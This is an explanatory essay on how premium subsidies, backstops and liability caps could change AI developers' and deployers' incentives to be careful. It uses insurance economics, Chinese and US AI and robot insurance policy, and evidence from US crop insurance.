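# Would government-subsidized insurance for deploying advanced AI weaken developers' safety incentives?

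## How insurance and premium subsidies change the incentive to be careful

Under an insurance contract, a policyholder pays a regular price, the premium, and an insurer pays for certain losses if they occur. Governments often help people buy insurance. The United States pays part of the premium for crop insurance, and China does the same for insurance on newly developed industrial machines. Similar help could speed the spread of advanced artificial intelligence. A company that wants to use an AI model in its product or business (a deployer), or the company that built the model (a developer), may hold back because one bad failure could bring claims too large to pay. Cheap insurance removes that obstacle, but it may also remove a reason to prevent the failure.

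The worry that insurance makes people careless is much older than AI. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, recounts that early nineteenth-century opinion would have held it immoral to insure people against the damages they owe to others, and that the Soviet Union banned such cover. Liability insurers now make more than 90% of the payments that injured people receive under American tort law, without any obvious collapse in carefulness. Shavell's explanation is that insurers write the terms of their policies to keep customers careful. A government subsidy for the insurance can weaken those terms.

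### The basic terms

Moral hazard occurs when people take less care, or more risks, because someone else will pay for the loss, as when a driver with full theft cover stops locking the car. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, attribute it to the behavior a contract leaves unspecified. An insurer can require a fire extinguisher, but no car policy can specify how much attention the driver must pay to the road. The driver makes all the effort of paying attention but gets only part of the benefit, and so pays too little attention.

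Adverse selection is the tendency of those with the highest risk to buy the most insurance when the price does not reflect their risk. If flood cover costs the same everywhere, the owners of houses that flood every few years sign up first. Adverse selection arises because the buyer knows something before signing that the insurer does not, whereas moral hazard concerns what the buyer does afterwards. Researchers have trouble telling the two apart because either one produces more accidents among the insured. For example, banks in the Kansas state deposit insurance system failed more often than banks outside it. Yin, Kunreuther and White point out in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the scheme may have attracted banks that were already reckless or encouraged its members to take more risks.

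Insurance can change both the care level, which is how carefully people do something, and the activity level, which is how much of it they do. An oil shipper can reduce spills by training its crews better (care) or by shipping less oil (activity). For an AI company, less care might mean shallower testing, and more activity might mean a faster release schedule. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* lists both among the things to expect from a company whose insurer shares its losses.

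Insurers have three main defenses against carelessness: deductibles, risk-based pricing and loss inspection. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. With a $10,000 deductible, the victim of a $50,000 fire collects $40,000. Parra and Winter report that, in theory, a deductible is the best way to share losses when care changes the chance of an accident but not its size. When care changes the size, the best contract is nearly the reverse, with the insurer covering small losses in full and only part of the large ones. Risk-based pricing ties each policyholder's premium to their own expected losses, so a gas station that replaces a rusting fuel tank pays less for leak insurance. Loss inspection is checking, before or after a claim, what caused the loss and whether the policyholder took the required care. For example, an insurer might refuse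 a fire claim if it finds that the owner had disconnected the smoke alarms. Shavell notes that inspection after an accident can serve the same purpose as pricing before it. An insurer that cannot observe care when it sells the policy may still be able to observe it when it investigates an accident, and can promise to pay only if the customer took the precautions the policy requires.

Even without insurance, a firm can have too little incentive to be careful if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it might owe and so is indifferent to the part it cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company would lose the same $100 million in any accident that caused more damage than that. It may therefore build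 a plant it should not build, and spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

### Three kinds of public help

A premium subsidy is public money that pays part of the price of an insurance policy, such as the US government's contribution to a farmer's crop insurance premium. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above the level that private insurers cover, as in the US program that reinsures insurers against very large terrorist attacks. A legal cap on liability limits what injured people can claim. Under a $10 million cap, the victims of a $100 million accident cannot claim the other $90 million.

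With a premium subsidy, the insurer still pays the whole claim, so it keeps every reason to price carefully, inspect and refuse coverage, but the policyholder has less at stake in the price. A government backstop changes the insurer's incentives too. An insurer has little reason to study losses it will never pay, and unless the government charges for the backstop according to risk, nobody's premium includes those losses. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the US terrorism and nuclear programs both charge essentially flat rates. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.) A cap on liability has the same effect on a firm as a shortage of assets, but it also applies to rich firms.

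### When safety work pays

Suppose that a firm has bought insurance and is considering some safety work. If it weighs only the money, it will do the work when

(1 − s) × (fall in premium) + (fall in chance of loss) × (deductible) > cost of the work

where s is the share of the premium that the government pays. The left side contains the only two ways in which the insured firm gains from having fewer accidents. Its premium may fall, though the firm keeps just the unsubsidized share of the fall, and it will pay its deductible less often. For an uninsured firm there is no premium, and the whole loss takes the place of the deductible, or the firm's whole assets if they are smaller. Damage to a firm's reputation, or time lost to an investigation, would add to the left side. Insurance rarely pays for these, so they are a reason for care that survives even full cover.

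Suppose a firm faces a 2% chance each year of losing $100 million, and could cut that chance to 1% by spending $400,000 a year on safety work. The work would prevent $1 million of expected losses a year, so it is worth doing. Whether the firm does it depends on how much of that $1 million the firm itself would save.

| Position of the firm | Yearly saving from the work | Does the firm do the work? |
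|---|---|---|
| No insurance, able to pay the full $100 million | $1 million | Yes |
| No insurance, assets of $10 million | $100,000 | No |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Full cover, risk-based premium | $1 million | Yes |
| Full cover, risk-based premium, government pays 80% | $200,000 | No |
| Full cover, risk-based premium, government pays a fixed sum | $1 million | Yes |

Full cover means there is no deductible. Leaving aside the insurer's overheads, a risk-based premium equals the expected loss, which is $2 million a year without the work and $1 million with it. A firm with such a policy therefore has the same incentive to be careful as a firm that would pay for the accident itself. Shavell's main point about liability insurance is that insurers preserve this incentive when they can observe care and set premiums accordingly. With a flat premium, the firm would pay the same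 with or without the work, so the policy would give it no incentive to be careful.

An 80% subsidy reduces the firm's own payment to $400,000 without the work and $200,000 with it, so the firm has no financial reason to spend $400,000 on the work to save $200,000. In this example, the incentive disappears once the subsidy reaches 60%, because the firm then keeps no more than $400,000 of the saving. A measure that had the same effect for $100,000 would still be worth buying at 80%. A subsidy that pays a fixed share of the premium therefore first eliminates the precautions whose benefits modestly exceed their costs, and eliminates those whose benefits far exceed their costs only when the share is very high.

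All this assumes that the insurer can observe the safety work. If it can't, it may still raise the premium after an accident. Parra and Winter show that this encourages care only when the accident record reveals something lasting about the policyholder. Otherwise, a competitive insurer has no reason to raise next year's premium because of this year's bad luck. The reward for care is still a lower premium, and the government still takes the same share of the savings.

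### More cover and more activity

A premium subsidy can reduce safety in three ways. It reduces how much policyholders save by lowering their own premiums, leads people to buy more cover, and makes the risky activity itself cheaper.

Shavell gives an example of how more cover can reduce care. A $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%, but the insurer cannot observe whether the customer takes it. A customer with full cover will not take it, so the fair premium is $10,000. A customer with only $60,000 of cover has $40,000 at stake and takes the precaution, because it reduces their expected loss by $1,200. Their premium is $4,200. Adding the $1,000 precaution and the remaining expected loss of $2,800 brings the total to $8,000, so the smaller policy is the better buy for most people and also keeps them careful.

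If the government pays 80% of either premium, a step that Shavell does not take, the customer's total cost is $4,640 with the smaller policy and $2,000 with full cover. The customer switches to full cover and drops the precaution. A subsidy of about 35% is enough to cause this switch for someone who cares only about average cost, and a smaller one is enough for someone who dislikes risk. This happens even though insurers are as careful as before, because the subsidy lowers the price of full cover and so leads the customer to give up the partial cover that encouraged precaution without monitoring by the insurer.

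Buyers do respond in this way, at least in how much insurance they choose. American farmers pick a coverage level, which is the percentage of their usual harvest or revenue that the policy guarantees. Babcock and Hart (2005), in *Influence of the Premium Subsidy on Farmers’ Crop Insurance Coverage Decisions*, explain that before 2000 the government paid the same subsidy per acre at every level from 65% to 85%, so farmers who wanted more than 65% had to pay the extra premium themselves, and few did. A law passed in 2000 made the subsidy a large share of the premium at each level instead, which halved the farmer's cost of moving from 65% to 75%. Between 1998 and 2002, among acres with at least 65% coverage under the standard harvest insurance, the share with more than 65% rose from 16% to 47% for corn, from 17% to 69% for soybeans and from 8% to 46% for wheat. The subsidy may not explain all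 of this increase. Using differences between counties as well, Babcock and Hart estimated that returning to a constant subsidy per acre would cut purchases of high coverage by 36% on average. Buying more coverage does not by itself show that farmers took less care.

A premium subsidy can make a business worth running even when it costs society more than it earns. With an unsubsidized, risk-based premium, the firm with the $100 million risk must earn $1.4 million a year to cover the $1 million premium and the safety work. That is also the business's total cost to society. If the government pays 80% of the premium, the firm skips the safety work and pays $400,000, so a business that earns $500,000 a year goes ahead while causing expected losses of $2 million. Logue and Ben-Shahar (2016) argue in *The Perverse Effects of Subsidized Weather Insurance* that subsidized storm insurance in the United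 States has had this effect, leading to excessive building and rebuilding on land threatened by storms and erosion.

The level of activity matters particularly for a new technology, because insurers may be able to measure how much a company uses it long before they can judge how safely. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even a crude AI premium, based only on a company's size, sector and scale of deployment, would restrain the industry because it would rise with deployment. A proportional subsidy also weakens that restraint.

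### Proportional and fixed-sum subsidies

A proportional subsidy pays a fixed share of the premium, so it grows with the premium, while a fixed-sum subsidy stays the same whatever the premium. Suppose the government gives the same firm $800,000 a year towards its insurance. The firm pays $1.2 million if it neglects the safety work and $200,000 if it does the work. Under the 80% subsidy, it would pay $400,000 if it neglected the work and $200,000 if it did the work. Doing the work therefore saves the firm $1 million in premiums under the fixed-sum subsidy, but only $200,000 under the proportional one. The government also spends less, because it pays $800,000 for a firm that does the work instead of $1.6 million for a firm that neglects it. So the form of a subsidy matters as well as its size, a prediction that can be tested against the history of subsidized insurance.

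A fixed sum preserves the full incentive to be careful only if it stays below the premium a careful firm would pay, or if the firm can keep the excess. A grant of $1.6 million would more than cover the careful firm's $1 million premium. If the firm could not keep the difference, the safety work would save it only $400,000, exactly what the work costs. A fixed sum also does little to limit how much business firms do. With an $800,000 grant, the firm can run a business that earns just over $600,000 a year, although the true cost is still $1.4 million. The result is too much of the business, even though the firm takes the right amount of care.

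A subsidy that does not grow with coverage can still grow with risk. Before 2000, the American crop subsidy did not increase when a farmer bought more coverage, but by Babcock and Hart's formulas it was larger where the basic premium rate was higher, so riskier land drew more public money per acre. That design addressed the temptation to over-insure but left the other two routes open. Babcock (2011) argued in *Time to Revisit Crop Insurance Premium Subsidies?* that a set dollar amount would stop farmers from buying more insurance than they would choose with their own money. He expected insurance companies and their agents to oppose it strongly, because the proportional subsidy helps them sell more expensive policies.

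Another approach is to provide aid separately from the premium. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School (2013) proposed that the US flood program charge every household a risk-based price, give poorer households a voucher, and require work to protect the house, paid for with a low-interest loan. Such a voucher preserves the reward for being careful only if its value doesn't fall whenever the premium does.

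### How careful would the firm be without insurance?

With an 80% subsidy, the firm gains $200,000 from the safety work, compared with $1 million under an unsubsidized, risk-based policy. But an uninsured firm with $10 million in assets gains only $100,000, so the subsidized policy doubles its reward for care. This is still too little to justify the $400,000 program, but it would justify a similar one costing $150,000. Subsidized insurance should be judged against how careful the firm would be without insurance, and it might not be very careful. Trout's 2025 article relies on the same idea, that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard when something else has already made firms too careless. The standard cause is a shortage of assets, and others are a race for market share, the expectation of a government bailout, and overconfidence. How far AI companies fit this description is an empirical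 question.

However, a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance in the first place, as Shavell pointed out in 1986. Nine-tenths of the $2 million premium would pay for losses that a firm with $10 million never expects to bear. Going without insurance costs the firm $200,000 a year on average, so if it considers only average cost, it will not buy until the subsidy reaches 90%. At 90%, it keeps $100,000 of the saving from the safety work, the same amount it gained when uninsured. A proportional subsidy therefore cannot make such a firm more careful if price is its only reason to buy. The subsidy improves care only when the firm would buy at a smaller subsidy because its owners dislike risk, its customers insist on cover, or the law requires it.

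Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot. For the firm with $10 million, compulsory full coverage at a flat premium would remove even the $100,000 reward for care that it started with.

Gas stations in the American Midwest provided something close to a test of whether subsidized insurance makes owners less careful. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Many were small businesses, and a serious leak could cost more than all of a station's future profits. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered leaks largely at public expense and charged stations a price that did not depend on their risk. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois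 funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for leak-prone tanks.

Yin and colleagues found that after the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Owners had begun to close or replace old tanks before they failed. Adverse selection is an unlikely explanation, because every owner had to have insurance and none had reason to pay a private insurer while a public fund was available. The result is good evidence that pricing changes the behavior of firms with little to lose. We can't tell from it how much of the effect came from ending the flat price and how much from ending the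 subsidy, since Michigan ended both at once. We also can't tell how careful the stations would have been with no insurance, because the law required them all to have it.

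## Public support for AI insurance in China and the United States

Neither China nor the United States has set up a public fund for AI accidents like the Midwestern funds for leaking fuel tanks. China's government has told insurers to cover AI, and Shanghai pays part of the premium for some related insurance. But no Chinese program is known to subsidize premiums for AI models, AI software or robots. The US government has no program for AI insurance, and state regulators are letting insurers exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

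| Measure | Type of help | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's 20 national measures on technology insurance | Other: instructions to insurers, plus a planned risk reserve | Published in March 2026 |
| Chinese insurance pools for AI and for robots | Other: insurers share losses among themselves | Set up in May and September 2026 |
| Shenzhen district subsidies and vouchers | Premium subsidy | Draft plan, with no rate for AI |
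| Shanghai subsidy for insuring medical and elder-care products | Premium subsidy | Announced in 2025, not designed for AI |
| US federal payment of the largest AI losses | Backstop | Proposed |
| US database of AI incidents | Other: information for insurers | Proposed |
| Licensed auditors of AI systems in the US | Other: information for insurers | Connecticut pilot due to start in July 2027; federal version proposed |

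### China's twenty measures

In March 2026, four Chinese agencies, including the science ministry and the insurance regulator, published 20 measures to expand "sci-tech insurance", which covers the risks of developing and using new technology. They want insurers to cover lost research spending, technologies that fail on their way out of the laboratory, and problems with the first batch of a product. According to Trivium China's *MoST calls on insurance industry to support innovation* (2026), the agencies named seven priority fields, including AI and "embodied intelligence" (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot). They also encouraged insurers to sell small technology firms simpler and more affordable policies, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026).

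These are instructions to insurers, and Xinhua's summary gives no premium subsidy rate. But an instruction can have some of the effects of a subsidy when the state controls the insurer, as it does with the People's Insurance Company of China (PICC), the country's largest property insurer. If PICC charged AI companies less than their expected losses to meet a policy goal, the state would bear part of the cost as a shareholder, and that cost would not appear in any budget. There is no direct evidence that PICC does this.

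The measures may also lead to something like a backstop. Gregory Allen describes a planned national risk reserve in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The reserve would support insurance in the priority fields, starting with pilots around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area, which includes Shenzhen. Allen does not say who would pay into it. The reserve will be a backstop only if the government pays into it, because otherwise insurers would still bear the losses as a group.

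The official statistics make it hard to tell how much of this insurance concerns AI. Xinhua reported that technology insurance covered about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of risk in 2025. The premiums that companies paid would be far smaller. Premiums rose by 44% that year, while Allen puts growth across the insurance industry at about 7.4%. China Daily's *Government departments propose measures to boost the quality of technology insurance* (2026) instead gives 44% as the growth in coverage.

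Even the coverage figure depends heavily on what counts as technology insurance. PICC alone claims to have provided more than 41 trillion yuan of cover to technology firms and projects in 2025, five times the national total (张, *中国人保发挥保险保障功能 服务国家战略和民生保障*, 2026). PICC must be using a much broader definition, perhaps one that includes any policy sold to a technology company.

### Insurance pools

In an insurance pool, several insurers cover a risk together and divide the premiums and losses in agreed proportions. The March measures called for pools in strategically important fields where the possible losses are large or insurers cannot spread them well enough. In May, 13 insurers formed China's first pool for the AI industry in Shenzhen, though CCPIT's *China advances push for sectoral insurance pools* (2026) still described the country as exploring the idea in August. The Shenzhen pool has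 six divisions, covering AI models, computing infrastructure, intelligent driving, unmanned equipment, low-altitude aviation and biomedicine, according to 薛's *共保体加速落地* (2026).

Pools exist because a single insurer may not be able to bear the largest losses. An executive at China Re, a reinsurer, gave 薛 the example of a computing center. One disaster could destroy a lot of expensive equipment, interrupt every customer's business and bring claims from third parties. The stored data also exposes the center to cyberattack.

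Insurers in a pool pay every claim with their own money, so a pool is not a backstop, and the insurers as a group still have reason to price and inspect carefully. But an insurer with a tenth of the risk gains only a tenth of the benefit from an inspection, so the members need to share the work. A pool for commercial spaceflight in Guangdong has common rules for underwriting, risk control and claims. Pools are better at spreading one large loss than many simultaneous ones. If a fault in a popular AI model harmed thousands of businesses, every member of the pool would face claims at the same time.

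Several Chinese researchers want the government to contribute public money. Su Mu and Zhou Daishu, of a research academy for science and technology strategy, suggested that the government support pools with subsidies or a fund to compensate insurers for losses. Wei Li, a finance professor at Renmin University, proposed subsidies, tax breaks and a similar fund for technology insurance in general, but all of these measures remain proposals. A subsidy that reduced customers' premiums would weaken their reward for care, as the previous section described, and a fund that repaid insurers would give insurers less reason to demand care.

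### The first Chinese policies for AI and robots

PICC has piloted insurance for generative AI. According to CSIS, the insurance covers claims that the AI's output infringed someone's intellectual property, misused their likeness or damaged their reputation. In October 2026, PICC launched a broader plan for companies that use AI, combining insurance with help in preventing losses, as 凤凰网 reported in *中国人保承办2026金融街论坛保险大会科技保险分论坛，探索保险服务科技创新发展新路径* (2026).

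Policies for robots are further along. Ping An, CPIC and PICC, three of China's leading property insurers, all introduced them in the autumn of 2025, as zhangxinyue reported in *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* (2025). PICC's version covers damage to the robot and injuries to other people, and pays even when the cause is a cyberattack or a faulty algorithm. It excludes losses from deliberate malicious manipulation. The effect of such a policy on safety depends on who buys it and which mistakes it covers:

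- **A robot-hand company.** In September 2026, CPIC insured a Beijing company against damage to its robotic hands and against injuries and property damage that the hands cause to others, according to 青岛新闻网's *中国太保产险首发具身智能机器人关键零部件保险* (2026). The cover for damage to the hands extends to defects in design and materials, so if the buyer designs the hands itself, the policy pays for errors that it could have prevented.
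- **A leasing company.** The first policy from a new robot insurance pool in Beijing pays for repairs to a leasing company's wheeled robots after the maker's warranty expires, according to 阿尔法工场's *人保财险北京市分公司牵头落地北京智能机器人共保体全市首单* (2026). The leasing company therefore has less reason to choose durable robots or maintain them well. The maker can sell robots more easily without having to improve them.
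- **Almost anyone with a robot.** Under the standard terms of the online insurer ZhongAn, set out in 众安在线's *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), a robot's maker, owner, user or manager can buy cover. The policy pays for damage to the robot that results from the operator's inexperience or negligence.

Insurers have some ways to keep these customers careful. PICC told the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) that it bases its prices for humanoid robots on its records of industrial and service robots, then adjusts them for the robot's safety level, working environment and repair costs. Its staff also visit laboratories and factories to examine the machines. Ping An's contracts allow it to revise its prices as it learns the actual losses. Some policies leave part of the risk with the customer, such as one from PICC's Suzhou branch that covers delivery robots for up to 1 million yuan (about $145,000) in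 third-party claims.

Other defenses are weak. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told zhangxinyue that insurers give too little weight to how often customers use their robots, which makes premiums "artificially low". If a company can double its robots' working hours without paying more, its premium gives it no reason to limit their use. CPIC's Ningbo branch partly addresses this by offering daily and weekly prices.

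Inspecting losses is harder still, because when a robotic arm's sensor fails, the cause may be the operator or the algorithm, and an insurer often can't tell which without the robot's internal data. Without knowing the cause, it can't refuse to pay for losses caused by carelessness. Asia Insurance Review reports that China's insurance association is preparing model clauses for humanoid robots (*China's insurance association plans to introduce model clauses for humanoid robot insurance*, 2026), but these won't solve the problem unless robot makers also share their data.

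### Does any Chinese government already pay AI premiums?

Some governments in China subsidize insurance for new technology, and others subsidize AI, but no known program subsidizes insurance for AI. One may exist, perhaps among the provincial schemes for newly released domestic software.

Shenzhen has come closest to subsidizing AI insurance. The city's finance office (深圳市地方金融管理局) published a draft plan for 2026 to 2028, *深圳市关于保险业助力科技创新和产业发展的行动方案（2026-2028年）*. The draft encourages insurers to develop products for every part of the AI industry and to offer AI companies safety testing. It also urges the city's districts to promote specialized insurance with premium subsidies and "technology insurance vouchers", but it sets no subsidy rate, ceiling or safety condition for AI.

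Under another proposal in the draft, companies could spend city research grants on technology insurance. If the grant is a fixed sum that does not depend on the premium, a company with a lower premium has more left for research, so the grant preserves the incentive to be careful.

Shanghai already subsidizes premiums for two related kinds of insurance. One subsidy, announced in 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于开展生物医药人体临床试验责任保险、产品责任保险工作的通知* (2025), supports liability insurance for clinical trials, medical products and elder-care technology. Companies that develop, make or sell these products can apply, and the insurance covers harm to patients and users. Robots that help elderly people might qualify as elder-care technology, so Shanghai could already be subsidizing insurance for some AI products. It is unclear whether any robot maker has received the subsidy.

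The other subsidy pays 50% of the premium when a small technology firm insures its bank loan, under 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于开展科技贷款保费补贴工作的通知* (2026). The firm receives the subsidy, but the insurance protects the bank if the firm fails to repay, and it has nothing to do with AI accidents. The city pays only after the firm has repaid the loan or the bank has agreed to renew it, so the firm has an extra reason not to default. A government could similarly refund part of an AI company's premium after a year without a serious accident. But the company would then also have a reason to hide accidents, which are easier to conceal than an unpaid loan.

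Local governments that support the robot industry directly may not subsidize insurance at all. Under 上海市闵行区经济委员会's *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026), Shanghai's Minhang district pays up to 30% of the cost of developing key robot parts, capped at 30 million yuan, and up to 30% of computing costs, capped at 5 million yuan a year. Companies that buy another firm's robot products and adapt them can get back 30% of the price, up to 3 million yuan. The district also pays fees for loan guarantees, but not premiums for accident insurance. The purchase subsidies raise the activity level by putting more robots to work, but they don't change the owner's share of the cost of each accident.

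China's main precedent for subsidizing insurance premiums on new technology is its national scheme for first-set equipment, meaning newly developed domestic machines without an established market. The machine's maker applies for the subsidy, and officials set the amount as a share of the machine's value (上海市经济信息化委, 2026).

### The American retreat

American companies face a different problem, because they may soon be unable to buy ordinary insurance that covers AI. Most current business policies were written before generative AI spread rapidly and do not exclude it. Insurers and customers therefore generally assume that these policies cover it, an arrangement the industry calls silent cover.

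Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to do so. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to Allen's report. Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was used.

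The 80% is a share of requests, not policies, and an insurer with approval does not have to use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so. Allen thinks exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals.

Allen fears that this retreat will slow the adoption of AI, but its effect on companies' safety efforts is less obvious. Silent cover works much like the flat premium in the previous section's example, because the customer pays the same whether it tests its AI thoroughly or not at all. An exclusion gives a rich company a strong reason to prevent AI accidents, but it gives a judgment-proof company, whose victims may get nothing, a much weaker one.

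Specialist insurers offer policies designed for AI, but the amounts are small. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Several of these insurers supervise their customers more closely than a general insurer would:

- AIUC sells only to companies that meet its safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check them every quarter.
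- Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI performs worse.
- AXA XL covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, whose workings the customer cannot inspect.

The low limits also encourage a large company to be careful, since it must pay for any losses above them, but they have little effect on the incentives of a company worth less than $50 million.

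The largest AI developers cannot buy enough insurance either. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks, about a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay, from its own funds, to settle a copyright case. For now, then, developers bear most of their largest legal losses, although their contracts pass many other losses on to deployers.

### Is public support necessary?

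Allen argues that for many businesses an activity without insurance is effectively forbidden, so insurers' retreat could restrict AI more than any law Congress has considered. The market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and Allen thinks AI is spreading too fast to wait that long. Insurers are staying away because they cannot see how their customers use AI and because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Typical losses are also hard to predict. When AI systems confidently produced false information, Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake, while Google was sued for $110 million.

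The report makes four recommendations, none of which is a premium subsidy. The federal government would build a shared database of AI incidents. State and federal officials would jointly examine how broad the exclusions should be. Governments would license independent auditors to check AI systems, as Connecticut has decided to do in a pilot. Congress would prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses, with the industry paying first. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the auditor proposal, funded the report, so that recommendation warrants some caution.

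Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, scholars of insurance law, expect the market to adapt without government help. In May 2026, they wrote that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. Events partly support them, since the insurers CFC, Coalition and AIUC began to offer explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without public money.

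The disagreement is partly about speed. Insurers also excluded cyber risks before they sold specialized cyber policies, so their current retreat from AI risks is consistent with Abraham and Sharkey's forecast. But small policies for individual companies are weak evidence that insurers will ever cover a failure that affects thousands of customers at once. Abraham and Sharkey's argument is therefore stronger against subsidizing ordinary AI insurance than against a backstop for the largest losses.

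A successful market would not necessarily make AI safer either. In a 2025 study of cyber insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of requiring good security. Allen accepts this finding and uses it to argue for the database and auditors, which would help insurers tell careful customers from careless ones. Even a fixed-sum subsidy preserves the incentive to be careful only if insurers can tell them apart.

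Allen replies to the optimists that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. The government may indeed spend nothing, but its promise to pay could still make insurers and developers less careful, even in years without a catastrophe.

There is little evidence of the shortage of buyers that a premium subsidy would address. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, including China and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to add it. They might not actually buy it, but their answers suggest that for many companies, finding a willing insurer is a bigger obstacle than money. If so, a subsidy would go largely to companies that would have bought the insurance anyway,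 or would let the few insurers in the market raise their prices.

Small businesses are the most likely exception, since the Geneva Association found that they may struggle to afford the cover. Many may also be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages if they lost a lawsuit. A subsidized policy could therefore make them more careful if the insurer checked how they used AI and set their premiums accordingly, but less careful if it did neither.

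## Subsidized crop insurance: whether farmers took less care or more risk

There is no known premium subsidy for AI insurance, so the evidence has to come from older programs. The US government has supported crop insurance since 1938 and now pays about two-thirds of the premiums. Researchers have followed thousands of farms over many years, recording how much insurance they bought and what they spent on fertilizer and pesticide. They can use these records to check whether farmers with more cover took less care of their crops, and whether they planted more of them.

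### How the program works

Private companies sell the policies and handle the claims, but the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets the premiums, so an insurer cannot attract careful farmers by offering them a lower price. The USDA also pays the companies' selling and administrative costs and shares their gains and losses. Most policies pay when drought, hail, pests or another natural cause pushes a farm's harvest or revenue below the coverage level the farmer chose. Many also pay when crop prices fall.

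The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026) puts premium subsidies at about $15 billion in 2026, or 66% of all premiums. A budget law passed in July 2025 raised the subsidy rates by five percentage points at most coverage levels and three at the highest two, the first general increase in more than twenty years. The Risk Management Agency, the part of USDA that runs the program, published the current rates in a bulletin, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Amendment* (2025).

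| Share of usual harvest or revenue guaranteed | Government's share of the premium before the law | Government's share now | Government's share now, enterprise unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 55% or 60% | 64% | 69% | 80% |
| 65% or 70% | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| 75% | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 48% | 51% | 71% |
| 85% | 38% | 41% | 56% |

An enterprise unit combines all of a farmer's fields of one crop in a county under a single guarantee. A farmer with 75% coverage who lowers the full premium by a dollar saves 40 cents under an ordinary policy and 20 cents with an enterprise unit. The law also raised the subsidy from 65% to 80% for an add-on policy that pays when revenue falls across the county.

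The government pays the same percentage of the premium for every crop and county at a given coverage level, so growers of riskier crops receive more subsidy per dollar insured. If insuring $100 of a safe crop costs $5 and insuring $100 of a risky one costs $20, a 60% subsidy is worth $3 to the first grower and $12 to the second.

### Why insured farmers might use more fertilizer, or less

Insurance may not lead a farmer to spend less on the crop, because some inputs increase risk while others reduce it. A corn grower has to buy fertilizer before knowing what the summer's weather will be. The fertilizer adds a lot to the harvest in a good year but may add almost nothing in a drought. Economists call it a risk-increasing input because it widens the gap between good years and bad ones. Most regard pesticide as a risk-decreasing input because it prevents some of the worst harvests.

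Ramaswami (1993), in *Supply Response to Agricultural Insurance*, separated the influence of insurance on these choices into two effects. The risk-reduction effect arises because an insured farmer has less to fear from a bad year. The farmer moves toward the choices of someone who cares only about average profit, which means more fertilizer and less pesticide. The moral hazard effect arises because a larger harvest brings a smaller insurance payment. The farmer gets only part of the benefit of any input, and so uses less of all of them. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of moral hazard, which includes taking more risk.)

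For pesticide, both effects point toward using less. For fertilizer they conflict, and the result depends on how much insurance the farmer has. Consider a simple policy that makes up a share r of every dollar of lost harvest. In Ramaswami's model, one more dollar's worth of fertilizer is then worth this much to the farmer:

(1 − r) × M − (1 − r)² × R

M is the average value of the extra crop, and R is what an uninsured farmer would pay to avoid the extra risk. The second term contains a square because the cost of risk depends on the variance of income. A little insurance therefore reduces the cost of risk faster than it reduces the reward for a larger harvest.

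Suppose M is $3 and R is $2. Without insurance, the extra fertilizer is worth the $1 it costs. If the policy covers a quarter of losses, the fertilizer is worth about $1.13, so the farmer uses more of it. With half of losses covered, it is worth $1 again. With three-quarters covered, it is worth about 63 cents, and the farmer uses less than with no insurance.

Ramaswami also simulated how insurance affects the use of nitrogen fertilizer on corn. With realistic estimates of the fertilizer's effect on the crop, insured farmers used less of it than uninsured farmers at every level of cover. When he assumed that fertilizer made harvests much more variable, insured farmers used more of it until the policy covered about 70% of losses.

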